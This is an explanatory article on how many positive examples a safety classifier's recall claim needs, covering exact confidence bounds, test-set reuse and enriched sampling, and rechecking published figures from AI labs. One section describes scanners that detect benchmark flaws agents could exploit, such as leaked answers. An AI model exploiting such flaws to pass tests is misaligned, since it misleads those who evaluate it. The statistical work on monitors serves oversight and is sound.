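# Test sets for safety classifiers: how many positives a recall claim needs, and why reusing the set inflates results

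## Recall, test sets and the claim to be supported

A safety classifier is a program that flags an input, such as a chat message or a medical image, if it seems to belong to a dangerous class. A chat service may then withhold the reply, or a clinic may call the patient back. Before relying on a classifier, people want to know what share of the dangerous cases it catches. They measure this by running it on a test set, a collection of examples whose true class people have already established. How much the result proves depends on how many dangerous examples the set contains and what the developers have already used the set for.

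Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built one such classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, it works like an email spam filter, flagging worrying conversations about nuclear weapons but not those about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's list of warning signs and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts that its staff had generated. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported the same figures.

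Medicine has similar classifiers. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), by Chen, Lu and Simonetti of the US Food and Drug Administration, discusses phone apps that check a photograph of the skin for signs of disease. Here the dangerous case is a diseased patient, and the serious error is to miss the disease.

### The basic quantities

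Take an invented filter that must catch requests for help with weapons. Its developers run it on 200 such requests and 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for weapons help | 192 | 8 | 200 |
| Harmless request | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

A positive is an example that belongs to the class the filter must catch, whether or not the filter flags it. This set has 200 positives. Recall is the share of positives that the filter flags, here 192 out of 200, or 96%. The other eight are misses. (Doctors call recall sensitivity, and Anthropic calls it the detection rate.) The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the filter flags, here 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%. Prevalence is the share of positives among all examples, about 2% in this set.

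Prevalence in a test set usually differs greatly from prevalence in use, often on purpose. *Classifier uncertainty*, an article in PeerJ Computer Science, notes that medical tests often look for very rare conditions, and that test designers raise the share of positives to get enough of them without collecting too many negatives. Roughly three quarters of the prompts in Anthropic's nuclear test must have been positives, since that is the only way 94.8% recall and no false positives could give its overall accuracy of 96.2%. Positives are far rarer in real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its model would violate the company's harassment policy.

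Recall and the false-positive rate can stay the same after such a shift, because each uses only one row of the table, as long as the positives and the harmless examples are of the same kind as before. But the share of flags that are right changes a great deal. In the test above, 192 of the 272 flags were right. If the same filter is run on a million requests, of which 100 are positives, it catches 96 of them and also flags about 8,000 harmless requests, so only one flag in 84 is right. A false-positive rate that looks tiny on a test set can therefore still produce enough false flags to overwhelm the people who review them.

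### Why recall needs a false-positive rate beside it

Most classifiers compute a score for each example and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, and it adds them in both rows of the table. At the lowest threshold the filter flags everything, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 100% and it is useless. Any filter can therefore reach any recall, so a recall figure is informative only alongside the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

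One remedy is to combine recall and the false-positive rate into a single number. *Classifier uncertainty* in effect subtracts the second from the first. A filter that flags everything then scores zero, as does random guessing, and the invented filter above scores 95.2%. But this measure treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is seldom true of a safety filter. It makes more sense to set a maximum false-positive rate and measure recall within that limit.

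OpenAI's system card *ChatGPT agent* covers a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a slower model then examines the conversations it flags. OpenAI chose a threshold for the classifier that gave a recall of at least 95%, and reports a recall of 96.0% and a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 73.7%. The company says it accepted lower precision to get higher recall, knowing that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

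Precision depends on prevalence, so it cannot replace the false-positive rate. The two reported figures imply about 0.34 false flags for every positive in the evaluation data. The false-positive rate was therefore under 1% if biology made up less than about 2.8% of the examples, but 3.8% if it made up a tenth. OpenAI gives no prevalence alongside the figures, so readers cannot determine the false-positive rate.

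### Training, development and test data

Developers work with three kinds of labelled data, which differ in what they may influence. Training data may influence everything, because the learning procedure adjusts the classifier to fit them. A development set may influence the choices people make around that procedure, such as which version to keep, where to put the threshold and which weakness to work on next. A test set may influence only the reported result and the decision that depends on it, such as whether to release the classifier. The names can be confusing because many machine-learning papers call the development set a "validation set", while Chen and colleagues call the test set "validation data".

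Test data should be separate from training data because a classifier tends to do better on data that helped shape it. Chen and colleagues point out that developers use training data for much more than fitting, for instance to choose among models, and that an estimate from the same data is then likely to be too optimistic. They don't want developers to see the test data, and they want the algorithm frozen before anyone collects or unmasks those data.

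Keeping test examples out of training is the minimum. According to *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI evaluated the model's own safety training on data that did not overlap with the training set. But a set kept out of training can still influence development. Anthropic ran its synthetic nuclear prompts through the classifier, sent the results to the NNSA, refined the approach in response and repeated the cycle. Axios reports that the company used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Anthropic does not say whether the 94.8% comes from prompts that had played no part in the refinement. If they had played a part, the figure describes performance on a development set. The same doubt applies to the 96.0% for the biology classifier, since OpenAI appears to have chosen the threshold on the same data that produced the figure.

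### Measured recall and true recall

Even an untouched test set gives only an estimate of recall. Suppose the 200 positives in the table are a random draw from all the weapons requests the filter will receive. The true recall is the share of all those requests that it would flag, which nobody can observe. A second draw of 200 would contain other requests, some easier and some harder, so the number of misses would change even though the filter had not. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace the terms "true positive" and "false positive" to statisticians who asked what a random draw could reveal about a population.

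Chance alone can change measured recall enough to matter. A filter with a true recall of 94% will catch at least 192 of 200 positives in about one test out of seven. Someone who saw only that test would estimate the filter's recall at 96% or higher.

A lower confidence bound allows for this kind of luck. The 95% bound is the true recall at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% chance of occurring. For 192 out of 200, it is about 93%. If the test were repeated many times, each time on a fresh sample, the bound would be at or below the true recall at least 95% of the time. The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk is that of overstating recall, which is the error that matters for safety. All later bounds are one-sided 95% bounds unless another confidence level is given.

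The 95% describes how often the method produces a bound below the true recall. It does not mean that this particular filter has a 95% chance of a true recall above 93%, because for one finished test the bound is either below the true recall or above it. The calculation accounts only for chance in which positives were sampled. If the labels are wrong, the positives are easier than those in use, or developers have tuned the filter on the set, the calculation still produces a bound, but the guarantee no longer holds.

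Bayesian statisticians put a probability on the recall itself, which requires assuming beforehand how plausible each value is. *Classifier uncertainty* applies this method to a published test for whether a cocaine sample is of high purity. The test identified all 26 high-purity samples, a measured recall of 100%, and the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 89% to almost 100%. A lower confidence bound for the same data is also about 89%. The test correctly classified 75% of the eight low-purity samples, with an interval from 43% to 95%. The article collected 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 examples, and found confidence intervals for only one.

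### What a complete claim contains

Suppose a company will release a weapons filter only if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that the filter catches at least 95% of positives, at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The confidence level means that a filter with a true recall below 95% would pass no more than one time in twenty. The lower confidence bound on recall therefore has to reach 95%, so a measured recall of 95% is not enough. This is the usual reasoning in medical device studies, where, as Chen and colleagues describe, investigators may compare a confidence limit with a performance goal they set in advance. The invented filter fails this test because its lower bound is 93%, even though its measured recall is 96%.

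A complete claim about a safety classifier includes the population of examples it covers, the threshold, the recall, the false-positive rate, the confidence, and the number of positives the result is based on. Published claims usually lack several of these.

| | Nuclear classifier (Anthropic) | Biology topic classifier in ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
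| Population | Synthetic prompts | Prompts and replies meant to represent real traffic | Deliberately hard mix of real and synthetic cases |
| Threshold | Not given | Set for recall of at least 95%; value not given | Not given |
| Recall | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | Not given | Not given |
| Confidence | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Number of positives | Not given | Not given | Not given |

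Readers most easily overlook the population on which recall was measured. Two of the recall figures in the table are identical but cannot be compared, because one comes from clear-cut synthetic prompts and the other from cases that OpenAI picked for their difficulty. On an equally hard set for cybersecurity, the GPT-5.6 safeguards reached only 80.6%. The nuclear classifier's clean record also did not hold in real use. Anthropic found that when the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that merely discussed current events.

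The population that a recall figure covers can also shrink without anyone reporting it. Chen and colleagues imagine two skin apps that use the same diagnostic algorithm, but one rejects more photographs as too poor to grade. Its results look better because some of the rejected photographs were clear enough to grade but hard to diagnose. Suppose 200 diseased patients use this app, and it rejects 20 of their photographs and flags 175 of the other 180. Its recall is 97% if the rejected patients are excluded and 87.5% if they count as misses. Chen and colleagues recommend also calculating the worst case, in which they count as misses.

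The missing number of positives matters just as much, because nobody can compute a bound on recall without it. For the nuclear classifier, FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. If the published test used about that many and three quarters were positives, the classifier missed 11 or 12 out of about 220, and the lower bound is about 92%. This rough estimate generously assumes that the prompts were independent and that none of them had guided the classifier's refinement.

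So before it runs its test, the company with the weapons filter must work out how many positives the set needs for the bound to reach 95%, and how many times its developers can use the set before the bound is no longer valid.

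## How many positives a recall claim needs

The test must show with 95% confidence that the weapons filter catches at least 95% of positives. To find how many positives the test needs, we can treat each one as an independent trial in which the filter succeeds with probability R, its true recall. The positives can vary in difficulty, because R is the probability that the filter catches one picked at random from all those it will receive. But the model does assume that the result for one positive doesn't help predict the result for the next, which fails if the set contains near copies.

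### The zero-miss test

The smallest useful test allows no misses. A filter with true recall R catches n positives in a row with probability Rⁿ. For a filter with exactly 95% recall, this probability is 60% with 10 positives, 21% with 30, 5.1% with 58 and 4.8% with 59. The probability is even lower for a worse filter, so a filter with true recall below 95% passes a 59-positive test less than one time in twenty, which is what 95% confidence requires.

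In general, n must be large enough that Rⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R),

where R is now the recall to be claimed. For 95% the right-hand side is 58.4, so the test needs 59 positives. A claim of 90% needs 29 and a claim of 99% needs 299.

Dividing 3 by the acceptable miss rate gives a quick estimate of n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(R) is close to −(1 − R) when R is near 1. The estimates for the three claims are 30, 60 and 300. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works in reverse. After n positives without a miss, the true miss rate is at most about 3/n, so a filter that catches 150 out of 150 has shown a recall of at least about 98%.

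Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra positives than raising the recall claim. Sandro Paradžik, who derives the same formula in a blog post, notes that covering 90% of cases with 99.9% confidence takes only 66 samples, while covering 99% with 95% confidence takes 299. For the weapons filter, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the requirement from 59 positives to 90. Dakota, a software toolkit for simulation studies, also uses 59 as the default number of runs when the user wants a limit on 95% of possible outputs with 95% confidence.

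### Allowing some misses

A single unlucky miss fails the zero-miss test, so most developers will want a larger set and some tolerance. If the test allows one miss, the filter can pass in two ways: it catches everything, or it misses exactly one of the n positives. The combined probability is

Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹,

and this total must now be at most 5%. For R = 95% and n = 93, the two terms are 0.8% and 4.1% and the sum is just under 5%. Adding a term for each further miss gives the rest of the table.

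| Misses allowed | Positives needed for recall of 90% | For recall of 95% | For recall of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

The documentation for OpenTURNS, another engineering package, lists the same four numbers as the middle column, for cases where zero, one, two or three outputs may exceed the limit.

A filter that barely passes the 95% test has a measured recall of 98.9% with one miss, 98.4% with two and 98.0% with three. The measured recall is always higher than the recall the test supports, though the gap narrows as the set grows.

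Developers must choose the row before they run the test. Suppose they start with 59 positives, see one miss, and add 34 more to try to pass under the second row. A filter with exactly 95% recall then has two chances to pass and does so about 7.5% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

### The exact lower bound

The table is for planning a test. Once a test is finished, the number of misses determines what recall the result supports. For example, if a filter caught 95 of 100 positives, we can find the lower bound on its recall by lowering a candidate value for the true recall until a filter with that recall would have only a 5% chance of missing five or fewer of the 100.

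| Candidate true recall | Probability of five misses or fewer in 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 62% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 90% | 5.8% |
| 89.8% | 5.0% |

A measured recall of 95% on 100 positives has a lower confidence bound of 89.8%. This supports a claim of about 90% recall but falls just short of a full 90%, which would require at least 103 positives if five are missed.

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, or the exact bound, because it uses the probabilities of the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials) without approximating them. For m misses in n positives, the bound L is the solution of

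Σ C(n, k) (1 − L)ᵏ Lⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, …, m,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k positives the filter misses. With no misses only the first term remains, Lⁿ = 0.05, which is the zero-miss formula again. Nobody needs to solve the equation by hand. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 95, 6) returns the bound for 95 caught and 5 missed; the last number is always the misses plus one.

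The exact bound is conservative. Misses come in whole numbers, so the risk of passing a bad filter is usually somewhat below 5%. For instance, with 100 positives, a test of the 95% claim can allow at most one miss, and a filter with exactly 95% recall passes 3.7% of the time.

### Where the normal approximation fails

Many papers use a simpler formula. The normal approximation treats the measured recall p as the centre of a bell curve and estimates the width of the curve from p as well. Its lower bound is

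p − 1.645 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The factor 1 − p makes the formula unreliable when recall is high. As the measured recall approaches 100%, the estimated width shrinks to zero, as if the recall were known exactly. A filter that catches one positive out of one gets a lower bound of 100%.

Wilson's method also uses a bell curve, but it takes the width from each candidate value of the true recall rather than from the measured one. The bound is

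[p + z²/2n − z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.645.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| 95 of 100 | 91.4% | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| 192 of 200 | 93.7% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| 85 of 100 | 79.1% | 78.2% | 77.8% |

Wilson's formula gives a bound close to the exact one but slightly more lenient. Under it, 52 positives without a miss would support the 95% claim, and a filter with exactly 95% recall would pass that test 7% of the time. The normal formula is far less accurate. It would accept one miss in 53 positives, where the exact calculation requires 93, and a filter with exactly 95% recall would pass about a quarter of the time instead of the intended 5%.

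The normal formula can produce impossible values. *Beyond Anatomy* (Madani, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier of brain scans that was right for about 57 of 60 people. This is accuracy rather than recall, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper uses Wilson's method and reports a two-sided 95% interval from 86.3% to 98.3%. The normal formula would give 89.5% to 100.5%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the bell curve for large samples of independent observations. The paper argues that language model evaluations rarely meet those conditions, partly because developers increasingly use small, specialised test sets. It also finds that bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the test results, perform poorly. For example, if a classifier misses no positives in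 the test set, every resample also gives 100% recall, so the interval shows no uncertainty. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or better frequentist ones instead.

The same approximation also misleads people who plan tests. A common formula for the number of examples needed to measure a rate p to within a chosen margin is n = z² p(1 − p)/margin², with z = 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, recommend it for a rough estimate and calculate that an expected score of 80% with a margin of five points takes about 246 examples. That is reasonable at 80%, but with the same margin the formula gives 16 examples for an expected score of 99% and zero for 100%.

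In medicine, *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* uses the approximate formula at a sensitivity where it is already becoming inaccurate. The investigators expected a sensitivity of 95%, wanted a margin of five points, and calculated that they needed 73 women with cancer. If the assessment then caught 69 of the 73, or 94.5%, the lower end of the exact two-sided interval would be about 87%, not the planned 90%. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, on a tuberculosis test for cattle, compares the approximation with an exact calculation. For a sensitivity of 70% and a margin of five points, the approximation gives 323 animals and the exact calculation gives 353. Specificity is the share of healthy animals that the test clears, or one minus the false-positive rate. For a specificity of 99.85% and a margin of half a point, the approximation gives 231 animals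 and the exact calculation gives 696.

An exact method avoids this error, and *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* provides tables for medical researchers who want a Clopper–Pearson interval of a given width. The developers of the weapons filter need to know that its recall is above 95%, not what it is to within five points. The number of positives they need depends on how far above 95% the true recall is.

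### Power: giving a good filter a fair chance

The calculations so far limit the chance of passing a bad filter. A test should also pass a good one, and the probability that it does is its power. The zero-miss test has low power even for filters well above the requirement. A filter with a true recall of 98% catches all 59 positives only 30% of the time, and one with a true recall of 99% still fails almost half the time. Failing the zero-miss test is therefore weak evidence that a filter is bad.

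A larger set that allows more misses is fairer.

| Positives | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at true recall of 97% | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 28% | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 32% | 63% | 93% |
| 234 | 6 | 44% | 81% | 99% |
| 601 | 21 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

Each of the six tests has at most a 5% chance of passing a filter whose recall is below 95%. They differ in how often they reject a filter whose recall is high enough to pass.

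Planners conventionally aim for 80% power. A normal approximation gives the size, with R₀ for the recall to be claimed and R₁ for the recall the developers expect:

n = [1.645 √(R₀(1 − R₀)) + 0.842 √(R₁(1 − R₁))]² / (R₁ − R₀)².

The value 1.645 corresponds to one-sided 95% confidence, and 0.842 to 80% power. With R₀ = 95%, the formula gives 253 positives if the true recall is 98% and 631 if it is 97%. The exact calculation gives 234 positives with at most six misses, and 601 with at most 21. The formula overestimates by less than 10% in both cases, but the exact calculation is still worth doing because the planner also needs to know how many misses to allow.

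Because of the denominator, halving the distance between the expected recall and the claimed recall roughly quadruples the required test size. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, finds the same relationship in the problem of showing that a compressed model performs as well as the original. For one widely used benchmark, a margin of two percentage points requires 2,164 test items, and a margin of one point requires 8,656.

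Medical device studies routinely plan this way. *The Validation of Deep Learning-Based Grading Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial of software that looks for diabetic eye disease. The investigators set a target sensitivity of 85%, expected 89% from a pre-test, and calculated that they needed 580 positives. They used a z-value of 1.96, which corresponds to a one-sided confidence of 97.5%. With 1.645, the value for 95%, the same plan would need about 453 positives.

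If the guess at R₁ is too high, the test set will have too few positives. Suppose the weapons company expects 98% recall and collects 234 positives, but its filter's true recall is 97%. Its chance of passing is then 44% rather than 81%. Developers usually take R₁ from their own development set, which tends to overstate recall, so it makes sense to plan for one percentage point less than they measured.

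### Separate claims for subgroups

All of these numbers are for one claim about one population, and recall on a whole test set is not a reliable guide to recall on its parts. Suppose the filter must work in five languages and the test has 100 positives in each. It misses 12 of the 500, all in the same language. Overall recall is 97.6% with a lower bound of about 96%, so the filter passes, but it caught only 88% of the positives in that language.

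To claim 95% recall for every language, the developers need enough positives in each one. A test that allows no misses needs 59 positives per language, or 295 in total, but a filter with a true recall of 98% in all five languages would pass all five tests only about once in 400 attempts. With 234 positives and six allowed misses per language, it would still pass all five only 35% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs a power of nearly 96%, which requires about 400 positives per language, or 2,000 in total.

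This plan does not need a stricter confidence level as long as the company releases the filter only if every group passes. A filter that is too weak in some language will pass that language's test at most one time in twenty. If the company instead advertised whichever languages passed, it would need to correct for the number of tests.

Few developers have 400 positives for each group. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026), in *OxEnsemble*, work on medical images, where a minority group may have fewer than 100. They argue that a minimum recall for every group is more useful in the clinic than equal recall across groups, which a classifier can achieve by doing equally badly for everyone. They also give a formula for the recall that a classifier must reach on validation data with m positives so that its recall on a fresh set of n positives will probably be at least k:

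k + z √(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n)).

In their application k is 50%. With 100 positives in each set and 95% confidence, the classifier must then reach 62% on the first set, which is a sensible safety margin. For k = 95%, the formula gives slightly over 100%, which no classifier can reach. The formula is another normal approximation and should not be trusted so close to 100%, but the exact calculation also leaves almost no room for error, since a classifier can miss only one of 100 positives and still support a claim of 95% recall.

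### How many harmless examples

The other half of the claim is a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The calculation is the same, with false flags replacing misses and 99% replacing 95%. From the last column of the table of misses, the test needs 299 harmless examples if the filter may flag none of them, or 773 if it may flag three. If the true false-positive rate is 0.5%, a test with about 1,940 harmless examples and a limit of 12 false flags has a power of a little over 80%. Harmless examples are usually easy to get, so this requirement seldom determines how much work a test takes. The invented filter in the previous section flagged 80 of 10,000 harmless examples, which puts the upper bound on its false-positive rate at 0.96%, so it meets this half of the claim and fails only on recall.

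The filter must pass both halves, so the overall power is the product of the two powers. If each test has a power of about 80%, a good filter passes both only about two times in three.

A result of zero false positives can also rest on little data. If Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier on about 80 harmless prompts, roughly a quarter of the total, then by the rule of three that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to nearly 4%.

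### Published recall figures, rechecked

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, report how many positives they used to measure recall, so readers can recheck the figure. Their model finds risky accounts for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The test set held 1,000 accounts, of which 596 were risky. At a threshold where at least 95% of its flags were correct, the model caught 425 of the risky accounts, or 71.3%. The exact lower bound on recall is 68%, only about three points below the measured figure, because the test set has so many positives.

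Wu and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 1,000 accounts, which they acknowledge is optimistic, and the bound does not account for this. As a check, they applied the same threshold to a separate set, where 95.7% of the flags were correct. The high precision is also partly due to the mix of accounts, since 60% of the set were risky. At 95% precision, the model could have wrongly flagged up to 22 of the 404 other accounts, or about 5%, well above the 1% allowed for the weapons filter.

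The laboratories' figures are harder to assess because they are given without the number of positives. For example, the reported recall is 94.8% for both the GPT-5.6 biology safeguards and the nuclear classifier. That result would support a claim of 87% if it came from 55 of 58 positives, 90% if it came from 110 of 116, and 93.5% if it came from 948 of 1,000. It could not support a claim of 95% with any number of positives, because 94.8% is already below 95%.

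Even the 96.0% for the biology classifier in ChatGPT agent would establish a recall of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, only if the test had about 1,300 positives. These companies could easily publish the number of positives and the number of misses, so that readers could calculate the bound themselves.

This also happens in other parts of machine learning. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model is as good as the original. None of the publishers had stated in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, and five reported too little to judge whether the test was big enough.

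### What 100 positives show about a transcript scanner

One recent project planned its number of positives and published the calculation. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to scan transcripts of AI agents working through benchmark tasks. These scanners look for flaws in the benchmark, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. A positive is a transcript in which human graders confirmed such a flaw.

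The paper's target was about 100 positives. It calculates that this many would measure a scanner's recall of 85% to within 8.5 points, or give a lower bound of 77.8%. Both figures are right, but they match the exact method rather than the normal approximation the paper describes, which would give a margin of 7.0 points. For 85 detections out of 100 positives, the exact two-sided interval reaches 8.5 points below the measured recall, and the exact one-sided lower bound is 77.8%. The error is harmless because the exact method, which the paper seems to have used, is the better one.

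A second slip concerns the zero-miss formula, which Mohl and colleagues use to calculate how many transcripts people must read without finding a flaw before they can conclude that flaws are rare. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they correctly give 59 transcripts for a perfect reader and 119 for one who notices only half the flaws. For a rate of 2.5%, they give 99 and 199, which are the sizes for a rate of 3%. The correct sizes are 119 and 239.

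The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Similar transcripts tend to be caught or missed together, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent ones, and the true interval is normally wider than the calculated one. The paper suggests the opposite, that the calculated intervals may be too cautious if transcripts are strongly correlated, for instance because a benchmark generates its tasks from a formula.

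The project also fell short of its target. Mohl and colleagues estimated that if one transcript in ten had a flaw, people would have to screen about 1,000 to find 100 positives. To save effort, they had the graders read a mix of scanner-flagged and unflagged transcripts. Even so, they confirmed only 62 positives for leaked answers, 20 for ambiguous answer formats, 19 for tasks open to guessing and 10 for broken tools.

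With so few positives, a high measured recall is weak evidence that the true recall is high. The best scanner for detecting guessing caught 18 of 19 positives, which gives an exact lower bound of 77%. On the development set, the same scanner caught all 10 positives. The published interval for that result is 100% to 100%, but 10 out of 10 only supports a recall of at least 74%.

The way the team selected transcripts for grading weakens the evidence further. One scanner caught 52 of the 62 transcripts with leaked answers, or 84%, and the exact formula gives a lower bound of 74% for these counts. But the graders had read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, so each miss they found represented several more among the transcripts they had not read. After correcting for this, Mohl and colleagues estimate the recall at 70%, below the uncorrected lower bound, with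 an interval from 58% to 84%.

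## Which positives count in full: rarity, near copies, labels and match to use

The sample sizes so far assume that the positives are a random sample of those the filter will receive, that each result is independent of the others, and that every label is correct. Few test sets meet all three conditions. A test set of 300 positives may carry no more information than 55 independent ones, or it may measure recall on requests that no real user would send.

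### What a random sample costs

A random sample of real requests is the cleanest source of positives, because it tends to contain easy and hard ones in the proportions the filter will face. But people must read many harmless requests to find them. Mohl and colleagues planned for one flawed transcript in ten. If only one request in 1,000 is a positive, finding 299 positives, enough for a zero-miss test of 99% recall, takes about 299,000 labels on average. A team that wants a 95% chance of finding at least 299 would need about 328,000.

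The claim for the weapons filter is weaker, at 95% recall, but testing it still takes many labels. At the same prevalence, the zero-miss test takes about 59,000, and the fairer test with 234 positives takes 234,000. OpenAI forecasts a lower rate for harassment, 8.6 in 100,000. At that rate, even 59 positives would take almost 690,000 labels.

Lawyers face the same problem when they must search a huge archive for documents relevant to a lawsuit and hand them over. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues put a lawyer's time at $400 to $800 an hour or more in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (2013). At those rates and one document a minute, 299,000 labels would cost between $2 million and $4 million.

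The same budget often pays for training labels too, so Bagdouri and colleagues look for the split between training and test labels that minimizes the total. More training improves the classifier, and a better classifier needs fewer test examples to show that it meets the required recall. For the weapons filter, raising true recall from 97% to 98% cuts the positives needed for 80% power from 601 to 234, which saves 367,000 random labels at a prevalence of one in 1,000. Eventually, further training costs more than it saves on test labels. Under the procedure they propose, developers wait until that point to choose the size of the test set, then draw it at random, label it and use it once.

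### Enrichment and the misses it hides

Most teams cannot label hundreds of thousands of requests, so they enrich the sample, raising its share of positives before labeling. They search for suspicious words, collect user complaints, or take requests that a classifier has flagged. This saves a lot of work, but the test set then includes only positives that the selection method finds, so measured recall describes only those.

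If developers label only what the filter under test flags, every positive in the set is one that the filter caught, and measured recall is 100% whatever the true recall. Selecting examples with a similar classifier also inflates measured recall, but by less. Suppose an older filter finds 80% of positives, and the new one catches 98% of those but only 40% of the rest. The new filter's true recall is about 86%. On positives that the older filter selected, its measured recall will be about 98%, and it will pass the 234-positive test four times out of five. Measured recall is free of this inflation only if the positives that the selection method misses are no harder for the new filter to catch than the ones it finds.

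*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that finds pathology reports mentioning a cancer that a Kentucky registry must record. The test set holds 418,166 reports, 154,580 of them labelled positive, and the classifier caught 99.7% of those. But about half of the set consists of reports that nobody had read and that an earlier classifier, trained in Seattle, had marked negative. Hands and colleagues added these so that the set would resemble the registry's incoming reports, which makes sense for measuring false positives. However, if both classifiers miss a cancer in one of these reports, it counts as a correct negative and does not lower the measured recall. If one unread report in 200 were really a positive, and the new classifier missed half of those, its miss rate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.6%.

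Some positives may never have reached the registry. Until November 2023, an outside company's filter removed reports before delivery, and later labelling cannot recover any it wrongly discarded.

### Estimating recall from flagged and unflagged requests

To find out what a filter misses, reviewers have to read requests it did not flag. Suppose a filter receives 1,000,000 requests and flags 1,000. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 900 positives. They also read a random 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged requests and find none. The obvious estimate of recall is 900 out of 900, or 100%.

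By the rule of three, however, up to 0.1% of the unflagged requests, or about 1,000, could still be positives. The filter caught 900, so the lower bound on recall is 900 / (900 + 1,000), or about 47%. Reading more unflagged requests raises this bound slowly.

| Unflagged requests read, none positive | Positives the filter may still have missed | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 47% |
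| 10,000 | about 300 | 75% |
| 30,000 | about 100 | 90% |
| 60,500 | 47 | 95% |

To support the 95% claim, reviewers must read about 60,500 unflagged requests without finding a positive. Finding even one would lower the bound to about 92%. A zero-miss test using plain random sampling would need roughly as many labels. Knowing every positive the filter caught therefore saves almost no labeling for a high-recall claim, because the uncertainty comes from the positives it missed.

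Developers could label fewer requests by focusing on those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. This finds misses faster but barely tightens the bound. A filter with a blind spot gives some positives very low scores, and only a large sample of low-scoring requests can rule one out.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this kind of estimate for legal document review. In one example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses another 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it leaves behind, so true recall is 25%. If reviewers sample 100 documents from each group, the estimates average 31%, and about one sample in twenty contains no relevant unretrieved document, which gives an estimate of 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who test their own work an incentive to keep the sample small.

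The paper compares nine ways of calculating a two-sided 95% interval, using simulated collections modelled on a legal search competition. Intervals from the normal approximation contained the true recall only 86% of the time. Those from a simpler formula, which treats the positives as if reviewers had sampled both groups at the same rate, contained it 70% of the time. Webber recommends a Bayesian method whose intervals contained it 95% of the time. For each group, this method uses the sample to calculate how probable each possible number of relevant documents is. It then draws 40,000 pairs of these numbers, one from each group, calculates recall for each pair, and drops the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the recall values to get the interval.

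For one team in the 2009 competition, with an estimated recall of 86.5%, the normal interval ran from 83% to 90%, while the recommended method gave 62% to 88%. Even good intervals averaged 28 percentage points wide in the simulated legal collections, with about 4,000 labels each. The recommended method is also designed to be right on average over many collections, which is a weaker guarantee than a safety claim needs. In the example with 3,000 unflagged requests, its one-sided bound would be about 59%, compared with 47% from the exact calculation.

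How should reviewers divide their labels between the two groups? Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, answer this for classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail messages into categories such as travel and invoices. Labelling more flagged messages always gives a better estimate of precision. For recall there is a best ratio of flagged to unflagged labels,

√(odds that an unflagged item is positive / odds that a flagged item is positive).

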